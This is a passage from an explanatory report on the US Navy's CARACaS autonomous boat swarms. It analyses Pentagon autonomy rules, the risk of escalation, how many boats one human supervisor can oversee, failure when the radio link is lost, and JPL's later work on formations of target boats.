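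The 2012 text exempted certain weapons from senior approval if they defended crewed ships and bases under human supervision. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, which is the most important change for robot boats.

The directive does not use "in the loop" or "on the loop". Its own terms are easy to mix up, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained in July 2026. Applied to a speedboat heading for a Navy ship, they work like this:

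| Type of weapon system | What the sailor does | What the software does | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the speedboat | Tracks it and may choose when to fire | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop the attack | Selects the speedboat and fires | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | Switches the system on | Selects the speedboat and fires | Yes, before development and again before service |

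With a semi-autonomous weapon, the sailor may also select a particular group of targets, such as a certain flotilla of enemy vessels, but not just a type of target. If a sailor told the boats to attack anything that looked like a speedboat in the threat library, the sailor would not have selected a target, and the weapon would count as autonomous.

ONR's rule is stricter than the directive's requirements for a semi-autonomous weapon, under which the sailor can pick the speedboat and leave the moment of firing to the software. ONR requires the sailor to start the firing too.

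The current directive might even allow boats like these to fire on their own without senior approval, with a sailor able to intervene. It exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, which is very close to the threat that ONR described in 2014, but only if they target "materiel", meaning equipment. An attacker's speedboat is equipment with people in it, and the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate dictionary, so the Navy's lawyers would have to decide whether a crewed speedboat qualifies. The directive also exempts weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, even if nobody supervises them. That might cover the microwave device when its beam is aimed at an engine, but not when it is aimed at skin.

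A sailor controlled the gun in 2014 mainly because the Navy chose that arrangement, and the Navy could change it. Weapons exempt from senior approval must still meet the other requirements, such as legal review and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior approval for other weapons in urgent cases. Congress has since taken an interest in these waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a section of the 2026 defence act headed "Notification of waivers".

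On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and required a review of it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. There seem to be no reports of a new version, and the January 2023 version was apparently still in force in early October.

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". ONR's 2014 rule that a sailor must initiate fire fits the first description. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously.

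### What happens before anyone fires

ONR's rule covers weapons fire, and the directive covers force applied by weapon systems. Neither gives much guidance on using boats to surround someone. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the 2016 boats if, as Motherboard reported, they had no weapons.

Surrounding a crewed boat can itself start a fight. Suppose a patrol boat with six people aboard comes close to a Navy ship in the Strait of Hormuz, as Iranian boats often did without attacking. Eight uncrewed boats, at least one with a heavy machine gun, race towards it and surround it. The crew can't leave, don't know what the boats will do next, and may never have heard of ONR's rule. If a crew member panics and shoots at the nearest robot boat, the supervisor must deal with a vessel that has opened fire within sight of a Navy ship. The supervisor still decides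 whether to shoot back, but would not have faced that decision if the boats had left the crew a way out.

Patrol boat crews also provoke fights by accident, but a coxswain 50 metres from another crew can see that they are frightened and back off. A supervisor of uncrewed boats would have to notice their fear on camera.

By this stage the sailor also has a label for the vessel and sees a ring of boats around it, and both will influence the decision to fire. A vessel surrounded by eight boats looks like an enemy on a screen, regardless of why they surrounded it.

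*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) shows how hard it is to go against evidence that all points the same way. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos knew the scene in front of him better than a supervisor would know a harbour seen through a boat's camera, yet he had no reason to doubt what he was told. He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill, and that software should point out contradictions in the evidence. For a boat swarm, the sailor's screen would then show the label given to a vessel and why that label might be wrong.

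The boats' positions also limit the sailor's choices. In an invented example, the target is 1,000 metres south of the Navy ship, and eight evenly spaced boats surround it at a distance of 100 metres. Only one boat has a gun, and the software has put it on the south side, so it has to shoot north, towards the ship. The sailor can hold fire or send the boat a quarter of the way round the ring, which is 157 metres and takes about 16 seconds at 10 metres per second. A missed shot could still hit the boat directly opposite, as it could from any position in the ring. Software could take lines of fire into account when it assigns positions, but there is no published account of CARACaS doing so.

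Neither trial combined automatic labelling of vessels with machine guns. In 2014 people picked out the enemy, and in 2016 the boats that labelled vessels themselves reportedly had no machine guns. The worry is about a later system that would do both.

CSIS has argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be widened to include the software that picks targets and commands the force, as well as the drone or missile that delivers it. Its proposed definition still requires the software to be able to select and engage targets with no further human action, so CARACaS would fall outside it if a sailor controlled the firing. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and that looser test would include software that labels a vessel and surrounds it.

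### Can the boats afford to wait?

The Navy can reasonably answer much of this criticism by noting that surrounding a vessel, unlike shooting at it, is reversible. If the sailor sees that the vessel is a fishing boat, the boats can open the ring and return to their patrol, having done no more than anger the fisherman.

The boats can also wait before firing. Sailors under fire in a patrol boat may have to shoot back within seconds to stay alive. An uncrewed boat has no crew to protect, as Brizzolara pointed out, so the supervisor can let it take hits while finding out who is shooting and why. Meanwhile, if the ship sails on at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, it will be 3 kilometres further away after ten minutes, and there may no longer be any need to fire.

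The argument for waiting is strongest on open water, when the boats can keep the vessel surrounded. If it breaks through 600 metres from the ship at 10 metres per second, the sailor has one minute to decide whether to fire. A ship that is refuelling, as USS Cole was when it was attacked, can't sail away. Waiting also depends on the Navy being willing to lose the boats. They are cheap, but the 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels from senior approval, which makes it easier to field a weapon that fires to protect an empty boat. If the Navy used that exemption, it would give up much of the benefit of having no crew to protect.

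Another problem, which the reply doesn't address, is that commanders have less reason to hesitate before sending a boat to confront an unknown vessel if doing so puts no sailor in danger. A harbour might then have many more confrontations, though with fewer shootings in each.

### The critics of 2014

Tucker's article on the James River trial included three outside views on autonomous weapons. Only some of the critics' points apply to these boats.

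In May 2014, about three months before the trial, Noel Sharkey, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Sheffield, told Defense One that armed aerial drones were spreading much too quickly. "Don't make them fully autonomous," he said, because fully autonomous drones would spread just as fast. The boats stayed within that limit, since a sailor had to fire. His concern about how fast weapons spread is harder to dismiss, because the kit cost a couple of thousand dollars and fitted almost any small boat, and Klunder expected versions for aircraft and underwater vehicles. Once cheap software can find and surround a vessel, an owner with fewer scruples than the US Navy has only the firing left to automate.

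Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University in New York, objected that it is often very hard to tell a fighter from a non-combatant, and that this task relies on a soldier's judgement and "cannot and should not be outsourced to a machine". He also compared autonomous weapons to anti-personnel landmines, which kill without direct human control and which most countries have banned. That comparison doesn't fit boats that need a sailor to fire, but his concern about identifying fighters does apply, because the 2016 boats sorted vessels into harmless and suspicious. A mistake there led only to a boat following the wrong vessel, but on an armed boat the sailor would rely partly on the same label before shooting.

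The objection's importance depends partly on where the boats operate. Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close combat on land, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. That would apply to an escort in mid-ocean, where few vessels come near. But ONR tested its boats on a busy river and in a patrol area the size of a harbour, and it talked about straits. Fishing boats, ferries and pleasure craft make such waters more like Ramos's example of a city street, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

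Steven Omohundro, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thought that good design could reduce the dangers. But he worried about competition, because each side wants systems that are faster and less predictable than the enemy's, which pushes decisions towards the machine. That pressure was weak on the James River, where the enemy may not have moved. It is clearer in the 2026 targeting doctrine, which says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A sailor who needs 20 seconds to approve a shot uses a third of the minute in the example above, and after a close call somebody will suggest removing the approval step.

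Omohundro also warned that criminals or enemies could take control of autonomous weapons. The sailor's rule doesn't prevent this, and in one way it adds a weakness. A boat that may fire only on an outside command must receive that command by radio, and an attacker who can forge it doesn't need to break into the boat's software. The directive requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering. ONR's officials described switches that would stop a boat that misbehaved or lost contact, but none of the published accounts explains how a boat would check that an order to fire came from the sailor.

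## Could one supervisor oversee that many boats?

A sailor had to initiate any weapons fire and was also supposed to catch the software's mistakes. That oversight works only if the sailor notices a mistake in time while watching up to a dozen other boats.

Officials said in 2014 that the sailor would watch a screen showing a picture of the area with a radar overlay, and would need to step in only if a boat did not respond as expected. In 2016 the boats also sent status updates. Breaking Defense reports that the person only had to watch as long as the boats behaved correctly.

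On such a screen, it is much harder to spot a boat that is following a fishing boat it has wrongly labelled suspicious than one that has veered off its patrol, because its position on the map looks correct. To catch that mistake, the sailor would need to see the fishing boat, and officials did not mention camera pictures when they described the screen. Live video from 13 boats would also have been a poor fit for ONR's low-bandwidth design, though the sailor may have been able to call up one boat's camera.

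A sailor who saw a problem could stop the boat or take over the steering. The 2016 supervisor could also relabel a contact, and dealt with what Wolf and colleagues call exceptions, presumably situations the software could not resolve. Taking over a boat takes the most attention, because a person steering one boat through traffic can hardly watch the others, so a second supervisor would help a lot. The Office of Naval Research mentions "a human supervisor" for the four boats in 2016, while WorkBoat refers to "human supervisors".

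### Counting the sailors saved

The Navy's staffing claims sound like versions of one figure, but they compare different things:

| Claim | Reported by | What it compares or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people reduced to one | Tucker | Everyone needed for the whole manoeuvre, before and after |
| Three or four sailors reduced to one | Government Technology | The crew of a boat and the person overseeing boats remotely |
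| One sailor for 13 boats | Popular Science | The 2014 trial itself |
| One sailor for up to 20 boats | De Luce, Popular Science | What the system could do |
| One operator for 20 or 30 boats | Defense One | Future use |

The figure of 40 probably comes from multiplying the number of boats by the crew size. Thirteen boats with crews of three need 39 sailors, and with crews of four they need 52. Popular Science gives the saving as 40 to 50 people, which fits those crews, although it puts the usual crew at four or five, which would make 52 to 65. So "40 to one" assumes that each boat needs three or four sailors and, much more boldly, that a single person can replace all of them. If each boat needed its own remote supervisor, 13 people would be watching screens, and the Navy would still save 26 to 39 sailors.

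The larger numbers are predictions. *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats* (De Luce, 2014) reports that a single sailor could oversee up to 20 boats. Defense One quotes the idea of 20 or 30 boats as a unit under one operator, while Tucker gives 20 or 30 only as the size of a future swarm, which could have several supervisors.

One sailor may not have overseen all 13 boats, even in 2014. If people were steering some of the target boats by remote control, as the Navy's captions suggest, the trial needed several operators. The researchers' ship was also in the middle of the exercise, and nobody has published how many engineers aboard were watching the boats. The sailor's job was fairly light, since there was only one enemy vessel and it may not have moved.

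These figures exclude the people who launch, refuel and repair the boats. An uncrewed boat needs them as much as a crewed one does, and has nobody aboard to fix a small fault.

### What happens when the link breaks

Klunder told reporters that the system had three fail-safes, according to Tucker. Defense One describes two backup systems, each with an independent kill switch. De Luce reports that a boat would stop if communications broke off, and that two separate links could halt a malfunctioning boat. Popular Science mentions the automatic stop and one kill switch.

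These accounts are consistent if the three fail-safes were the automatic stop and two radio links, each with its own kill switch. This is a guess, since ONR has not published a list. The automatic stop works without a person, but a kill switch works only if a sailor notices the problem and presses it.

The automatic stop also gives the supervisor more control than the phrase "on the loop" suggests, because a boat that loses contact with the supervisor stops. But the system detects a broken link, not an inattentive supervisor. Many trains have a device that stops them unless the driver keeps responding to it. No account describes anything similar for the boats' supervisor, so a boat with a good radio link would have carried on even if its supervisor had fallen asleep.

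Stopping is sensible on a test river, where the worst outcome is a boat loose among other traffic, but much less so during an escort. Suppose five boats, spaced 72 degrees apart, surround a ship moving at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots. When one stops, it leaves a gap of 144 degrees. If the stopped boat was 300 metres in front, the ship reaches it in a minute and has to steer round it, perhaps in a narrow channel. If the boat's link returns after two minutes, it is 600 metres behind its place in the escort and needs another minute and a quarter at 25 knots to catch up.

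An attacker could cause this by jamming the supervisor's radio link. If all the boats lost the link at once, they would stop, and the ship would have to sail on without an escort or wait among them. Breaking Defense argues that boats that need little bandwidth can keep fighting when an enemy disrupts American networks, but they can't if the 2014 rule still applies. De Luce presents the fail-safes as precautions for the demonstration, so the Navy may have intended a different rule for service, but The Christian Science Monitor describes the automatic shutdown as part of how the boats would operate.

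Instead of stopping, a boat that lost its link could keep its place beside the ship or return to a meeting point. It would then be moving through traffic with nobody able to stop it, possibly carrying a machine gun. The Navy could reasonably choose to let an unarmed boat continue and make an armed one stop.

### The arithmetic of attention

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The robot therefore takes up this share of the person's attention:

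IT / (IT + NT)

If each robot takes a tenth of a person's attention, the person can manage ten. Dividing one by the share gives the fan-out:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the person has time to tend NT / IT others, and the "+ 1" counts the first robot. With remote control, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give the example of cars, since nobody can drive two at once. Their opposite example is a factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup.

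As an illustration, suppose that a supervisor gives each of 13 boats 20 seconds of attention in turn. By the time the supervisor returns to a boat, it has run unattended for 12 × 20 = 240 seconds. At 25 knots it covers about 3 kilometres in that time. The same calculation for other numbers of boats gives:

| Boats per supervisor | Time each boat runs unattended | Distance at 25 knots |
|---|---|---|
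| 4 | 1 minute | 0.8 km |
| 13 | 4 minutes | 3.1 km |
| 20 | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 4.9 km |
| 30 | 9 minutes 40 seconds | 7.5 km |

With 30 boats, each one could cross the whole patrol area of the 2016 trial between two looks from its supervisor.

A boat on patrol could easily go four minutes between checks. CARACaS recalculated its steering every second and the 2016 boats divided tasks among themselves, so they might have run unsupervised for an hour in quiet water. But a lot can happen in four minutes during an interception. In the earlier example, the boats reached a stationary vessel in 67 seconds, so a boat could leave the ship, approach the wrong vessel and help surround it before the supervisor checked it again.

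Supervisors don't have to check the boats in strict rotation. If boats send alerts when they need help, the supervisor can leave the others alone, and 13 boats may be manageable. Alerts work for problems a boat can detect, such as an overheating engine. But the mistakes that most need a human supervisor are those the software can't recognise, such as mislabelling a fishing boat, and the boat won't send an alert for them.

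### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an upper limit for robots that work independently and need help at different times, but boats in a swarm tend to need help at the same time. If eight boats reach a suspicious vessel at the same moment and each needs a 20-second decision, the last one waits 140 seconds. An attacker moving at 10 metres per second travels 1.4 kilometres in that time.

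In the Navy's favour, the eight boats might need only one decision between them, because they face only one vessel. The supervisor's work would then depend more on the number of contacts than on the number of boats. Four boats facing five contacts could be harder to oversee than 13 boats facing one, and if so, the Navy's claims about boats per sailor are based on the wrong count.

The supervisor may also fail to notice that a boat needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of delay to the formula as a wait time, WT:

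FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the average wait in the illustration is 20 seconds, each boat has to run unattended for 480 seconds instead of 240.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, mostly students and serving officers, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Failing to notice a problem accounted for 63% of the waiting time when the aircraft's plans needed few changes and 72% when they needed many, far more than queueing did. Some people forgot to attack a target and left an aircraft circling, and some let an aircraft fly into a danger zone. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the number of aircraft one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped.

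The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. That person was on the loop, as the boats' supervisor was. If the same percentage drops applied to a supervisor who could manage 13 boats according to the simple formula, the real limit would be between four and eight.

People did worst with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They concentrated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. So warnings on a supervisor's screen can do harm if they draw attention to the wrong thing.

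Only three people used each version, and controlling aircraft that attack separate targets is a different job from overseeing boats that guard one ship, so the percentages may not carry over. The direction of the effect is more credible. ONR helped pay for the study, six years before its officials told reporters that one sailor could oversee 20 boats.

Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, according to Olsen and Wood. They divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more boats, and a sailor who switches from a boat circling a speedboat to one with engine trouble also has to recall a different situation. The 20 seconds in the illustration might be enough for four boats but too little for 30.

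The supervisor's trust in the boats also matters. Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck, but the results were too high because people didn't trust the robots and stepped in early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and that the error grows with the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability. If a boat can run for four minutes but the sailor checks it every two, the sailor can manage seven boats instead of 13. A sailor who trusts the boats too much can appear to manage any number until one of them makes a mistake.

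### What a test would have had to record

Neither ONR nor JPL appears to have published measurements of the supervisors' workload, attention or errors in the two trials. The closest work was another ONR-funded project on the screens and controls for uncrewed boats. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) reports how quickly and accurately people responded while running one or two simulated boats. A redesigned screen, with spoken alerts and map information laid over the video, made them faster and reduced their errors.

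Osga and colleagues still concluded that boats might need better sensors and obstacle avoidance before one person could safely run several in cluttered waters. CARACaS was meant to provide both, so the James River trial could have shown whether it was good enough. Their report came out in August 2013, a year before ONR went from two simulated boats per operator to 13 real ones. The Navy later tested one operator commanding several target boats, but those tests don't supply the missing figures for 2014 or 2016.

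A useful test would have recorded when each boat began to need help, when the supervisor noticed, and when the problem was solved. Cummings and Mitchell got such times from mouse clicks and time stamps. The organisers could also have run the same scenario with four, eight and 13 boats to find the point at which adding boats stopped helping. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, because the amount of it they get done shows how much attention they have to spare.

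Another of their measures, the number of robots working effectively at any moment, would be misleading here. CARACaS boats keep moving when nobody is watching, so they would all still look effective. To test the supervisor, the organisers would have had to plant mistakes without warning, such as a harmless boat labelled suspicious or a patrol boat that reported the wrong position, and count how many the supervisor caught. They would also have had to run the test for a whole watch of several hours, since people lose track of what is happening when they are bored as well as when they are busy.

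## What became of the boats and the software?

In 2014 Klunder said that the system would be fully operational the next year, according to Defense One (2014). In another Defense One article, he said that deploying the boats was not ONR's decision, but that "all indications are that we'll have that inside a year".

No published account seems to show sailors on normal duty using CARACaS boats to escort a ship or guard a harbour. The 2016 trial was a second demonstration, and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) still described the technology as "being developed" in its release about the trial. Inside Defense later reported that ONR was examining further missions for the boats.

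One year was very short by Navy standards. Phillips (2025), in *Accelerating Capability to the Fleet*, writes that the Navy usually takes more than ten years to go from identifying a need to having the equipment in service. From 2022 he led a Navy project to supply small uncrewed boats much faster. It took 21 months to get four prototypes to the Pacific Fleet, and the sailors who received them still needed constant help from the software's developers. The Navy already owned suitable boats for CARACaS, but somebody outside ONR still had to ask for the system, pay for it and train sailors to use it.

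ONR kept funding demonstrations. Spatial Integrated Systems (SIS), the Virginia company that led integration for both trials, announced one for 2019 with eight boats of two sizes (company press release in RoboticsTomorrow, *SIS Advances Smart Multi-Robot Autonomy*, 2019). The aim was to show the value of cheap boats that factories could build quickly in large numbers. No account of the result seems to be public.

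The same release helps clarify how many boats were autonomous in 2014. SIS wrote that five boats performed as a team "under one operator, without safety riders or remote control". This matches Baker's figure, and a company advertising its work is unlikely to have claimed five autonomous boats if it could have claimed 13. The release also suggests that the operator on whom the Navy based its staffing claims was responsible for five boats.

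### Playing the attacker

The best-documented later use of CARACaS was on the Navy's HSMST target boats, the same type that made up most of the fleet on the James River. A Navy branch at Port Hueneme, California, sends these boats against warships to test the Navy's defences against fast attack boats. ONR had promoted the software as protection against another Cole bombing, but on the target boats it was used to simulate attacks.

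According to JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, most target boats needed one remote operator each, so an attack by ten boats took ten operators. The branch chose JPL and CARACaS so that one person could command a group. Vander Hook and colleagues describe the resulting autonomy unit, which plugs into a boat's control network and can be removed when it isn't needed. JPL got the software to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The version the Navy used cost $135, according to *Autonomous Swarms of High Speed Maneuvering Surface Vessels* (Halpin-Chan, Varahamurthy and Vanderhook, 2018).

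The operator uses a joystick to steer a virtual leader, a simulated boat whose position and speed the operator's station broadcasts to the real boats. The real boats arrange themselves around it in a formation the operator picks, such as a line or a wedge. One person can direct several formations by switching between virtual leaders.

Halpin-Chan and colleagues give three reasons for this design. It makes it easier to go from steering one boat to steering a group, gunners can't destroy a virtual leader during a test, and the software needs fewer rules for handing over the lead when a boat drops out.

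### Which boat goes where

In the simplest kind of formation, the operator's command gives each boat a fixed place. In the others, the boats work out for themselves who goes where, and this has to happen quickly when the operator orders a new formation at speed. In an invented example, two boats need these times to reach two places:

| Boat | Time to place 1 | Time to place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
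| B | 12 seconds | 30 seconds |

If boat A takes its nearest place, boat B needs 30 seconds to reach the other, and their travel times total 40 seconds. If they swap places, each boat needs 12 seconds, and the total is 24 seconds. The software picks the assignment with the lowest total.

The places move along with the virtual leader, so the software estimates each time with a formula for catching a moving point:

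t = d / (u_t cos θ + √(u_b² − u_t² sin² θ))

Here d is the distance between the boat and its place, u_t is the speed of the formation, u_b is the speed of the boat, and θ is the angle between the formation's heading and the direction from the place to the boat. Suppose the formation does 15 knots and the boat does 25. A boat 200 metres behind its place closes the distance at 10 knots and needs about 39 seconds, while a boat 200 metres ahead closes it at 40 knots and needs about 10. The formula ignores the time a boat takes to turn and any other boats in the way.

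JPL had to use the existing radio network, which carried only each boat's mode, position and velocity. Each boat therefore solved the whole assignment problem alone and relied on the others to reach the same answer. With three to ten messages a second, a boat at 25 knots travels 1.3 to 4.3 metres between messages.

Vander Hook and colleagues expected trouble when two boats were almost equally far from a place, but were surprised to find none. Every boat used the positions the others broadcast, so they all worked from the same data. A harbour patrol would not have this advantage with an intruder, which doesn't broadcast its position.

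### Keeping the boats apart

Under JPL's earlier steering method, a boat was solely responsible for avoiding everything around it. This worked badly in a tight formation, because a boat in the middle had neighbours on both sides and could only slow down. JPL then used optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, in which every boat assumes that the others are also avoiding a collision and makes only part of the change needed, so the neighbours move outwards a little and the boat in the middle gets through.

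This method has a weakness. It minimizes course changes for all the boats, so a boat stuck behind another may stay there when it should go around. JPL added a rule giving priority to the boat with the farthest to go. That boat ignores the others at first, and boats closer to their places treat it as an obstacle that will not give way. In 100 simulated starts from random positions, three runs without the rule had not finished when the simulation stopped at 300 seconds. All the runs with the rule finished, and the longest completion time fell by about 20%.

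Each boat also had a smaller safety circle, which operators could set anywhere from a few boat lengths to hundreds of metres. If two circles overlapped, the software stopped the boat.

### The people aboard

For most tests the Navy put a safety driver on each boat. According to Halpin-Chan and colleagues, the drivers trained to recognise abnormal behaviour, report it by radio in shorthand and stop the engines in an emergency. The operator ashore also had a command that idled every boat at once.

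Drivers stayed off the boats in rough seas and during live fire. They also stayed off when the boats ran so fast and close together that a wrong move could cause a collision in under a second, because no driver could have reacted in time. A remote supervisor would have been slower still, so the tests had the least human protection where a software error would have been most dangerous. Being "on the loop" means very little in such manoeuvres, since the supervisor can cancel the exercise but can't prevent the accident.

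The drivers also disliked some of the software's correct decisions. The fastest way into a new formation sometimes made a boat turn back against the group and then swing round in a hairpin, which the operators called the "Crazy Ivan". Drivers and observers tended to assume that a boat doing something like this had gone wrong. JPL came to favour manoeuvres that people expected, such as slowing down until the boat's place in the formation caught up with it, unless an odd one had a clear benefit. This makes supervision easier, because people need to know what normal behaviour looks like to spot a fault.

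### What the tests found

JPL and the Navy tested the system from 2017 to 2020 with up to four boats, off Oxnard, California, and at a missile range in Hawaii. In a week of tests in July 2018, the formations moved at 10, 15 or 25 knots, and boats could go up to 10 knots faster to catch up. Vander Hook and colleagues analyzed 37 changes of formation and found that the typical one took four times the minimum given by the catching-up formula, compared with 2.6 times in simulation. They suspected that waves, which the simulation left out, explained some of the slowest changes.

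Halpin-Chan and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same week, report that the boats completed all 38 test scenarios without a safety incident. The Navy had kept some of the formation changes secret from JPL. One operator ran the boats all week, which is good evidence that a person can direct four of them in formation. But the tests also needed a safety driver for each boat and a fully staffed operations centre, so they don't show that the system reduces staffing.

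In 2019 the Navy tested JPL's software over another week against a rival team's system, which used potential fields: each boat behaves as if nearby boats were pushing it away. JPL's boats generally got into formation faster, never broke the safety distance and received the maximum score. The paper's account is not independent, because three of its nine authors came from the Navy branch that ran the tests and JPL has not seen the other team's data. Still, the rival team and secret manoeuvres made this a much harder test than anything ONR described in 2014 or 2016.

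The only safety violations in JPL's checks followed occasional radio timeouts, which left a boat without the others' positions. Losing contact with the operator mattered less. In one long run, the shore station apparently lost contact with three boats, but they stayed in formation because they could still communicate with each other. Under the rule officials described in 2014, they would have stopped.

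The work ended on 31 December 2020, when JPL delivered the code and documentation. Vander Hook and colleagues write that the software was by then in active deployment. Nothing else in the public record comes closer to fulfilling Klunder's promise, though this was about five years late and on closed test ranges.

### How this differed from the harbour patrol

The target boats moved faster than most patrol boats need to, but they decided much less:

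| Decision | Harbour patrol, 2016 | Target boats, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs doing | The software | The operator |
| Where the group goes | The software, inside an area that people chose | The operator, by steering the virtual leader |
| Which boat takes which job or place | The software | The software, except in fixed formations |
| How to avoid other vessels | The software, using its own sensors | The software, but only for boats that broadcast their positions |

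*Autonomous swarms of high speed maneuvering surface vessels* (Vander Hook, Seto et al., 2019) calls this "human-in-the-loop control". The phrase fits the first two rows, because no boat changed formation unless the operator ordered it. After the order, though, nobody approved which boat crossed in front of which.

The target boats could not have patrolled a harbour. They had no way to detect a fishing boat, and their manoeuvres often broke the rules of the road, which did not matter on ranges closed to the public. People judged the waves and set the boats' top speed to suit. Vander Hook and colleagues call their product a test-range system "with some promise for real-world use", a far more modest claim than ONR's in 2014.

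### Is CARACaS in the Navy's boats today?

No public document seems to connect CARACaS, or its patrol behaviours, to a US Navy boat programme of 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) lists the current small boats, including the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). It reports that teams are developing government and industry autonomy software for GARC, and that work on a newer prototype, sUSV Next, delivered basic navigation and "collaborative multi-agent autonomy" for cooperative behaviours. That sounds like what the 2016 boats did, but the page does not name the software or mention CARACaS. Tyer's *NSWC Carderock Team Advances Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2026), an article about Navy engineers who study swarming tactics for uncrewed boats, does not mention CARACaS either.

 

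Phillips's account helps explain the absence. When his team studied small boats for the Pacific Fleet in 2022, it found that they were limited mainly by autonomy, communications and command software. Eight years after the James River trial, the Navy evidently had no finished swarm system that met this need, though the mission was different and Phillips does not say what it was. He asked ONR to help with autonomy, but it had too much other work. Johns Hopkins APL and a Navy warfare centre developed the autonomy instead. APL also has its own kit for the target boats and used it to run six of them at more than 40 knots.

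Code or ideas from CARACaS may survive in Odyssey, boat software sold by the shipbuilder HII, but HII does not appear to have confirmed this. Spatial Integrated Systems (SIS) took part in developing and testing CARACaS, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned maritime systems to be developed by Spatial Integrated systems*, and built its own product on technology licensed from NASA. Reisch reports in *HII Acquires Navy STP Participant SIS's Autonomy Business* that HII then bought SIS's autonomy business. Odyssey now runs the Watcher, a small boat for the Marine Corps that completed its prototype project in August 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Watcher sUSV passes DoW test*.

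### How the Navy supervises its small boats now

The Navy has published little about how many boats one sailor supervises. It assigns its small uncrewed boats to two squadrons for testing and experimentation, according to All Hands, so any arrangement may still change. Phillips gives the most detail. Near Key West in October 2022, a boat steered itself in open water while an operator with an emergency stop followed in a chase boat. Near ships and piers, a person steered it by hand controller. Off Colombia in July 2023, his team ran a boat from shore for more than two days without a chase boat. In March 2024 sailors were the main operators of the Pacific Fleet's boats, but chase boats were used again and engineers had to adjust the code.

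Commanding a large group is a separate problem. *Commanding the Swarm* (2026), a blog digest of a USNI News report, describes plans for specialist commanders who would direct surface, underwater and flying robots as one force. If the digest is accurate, the Navy was still deciding in February 2026 who should command a group of robot boats, more than eleven years after the James River trial.
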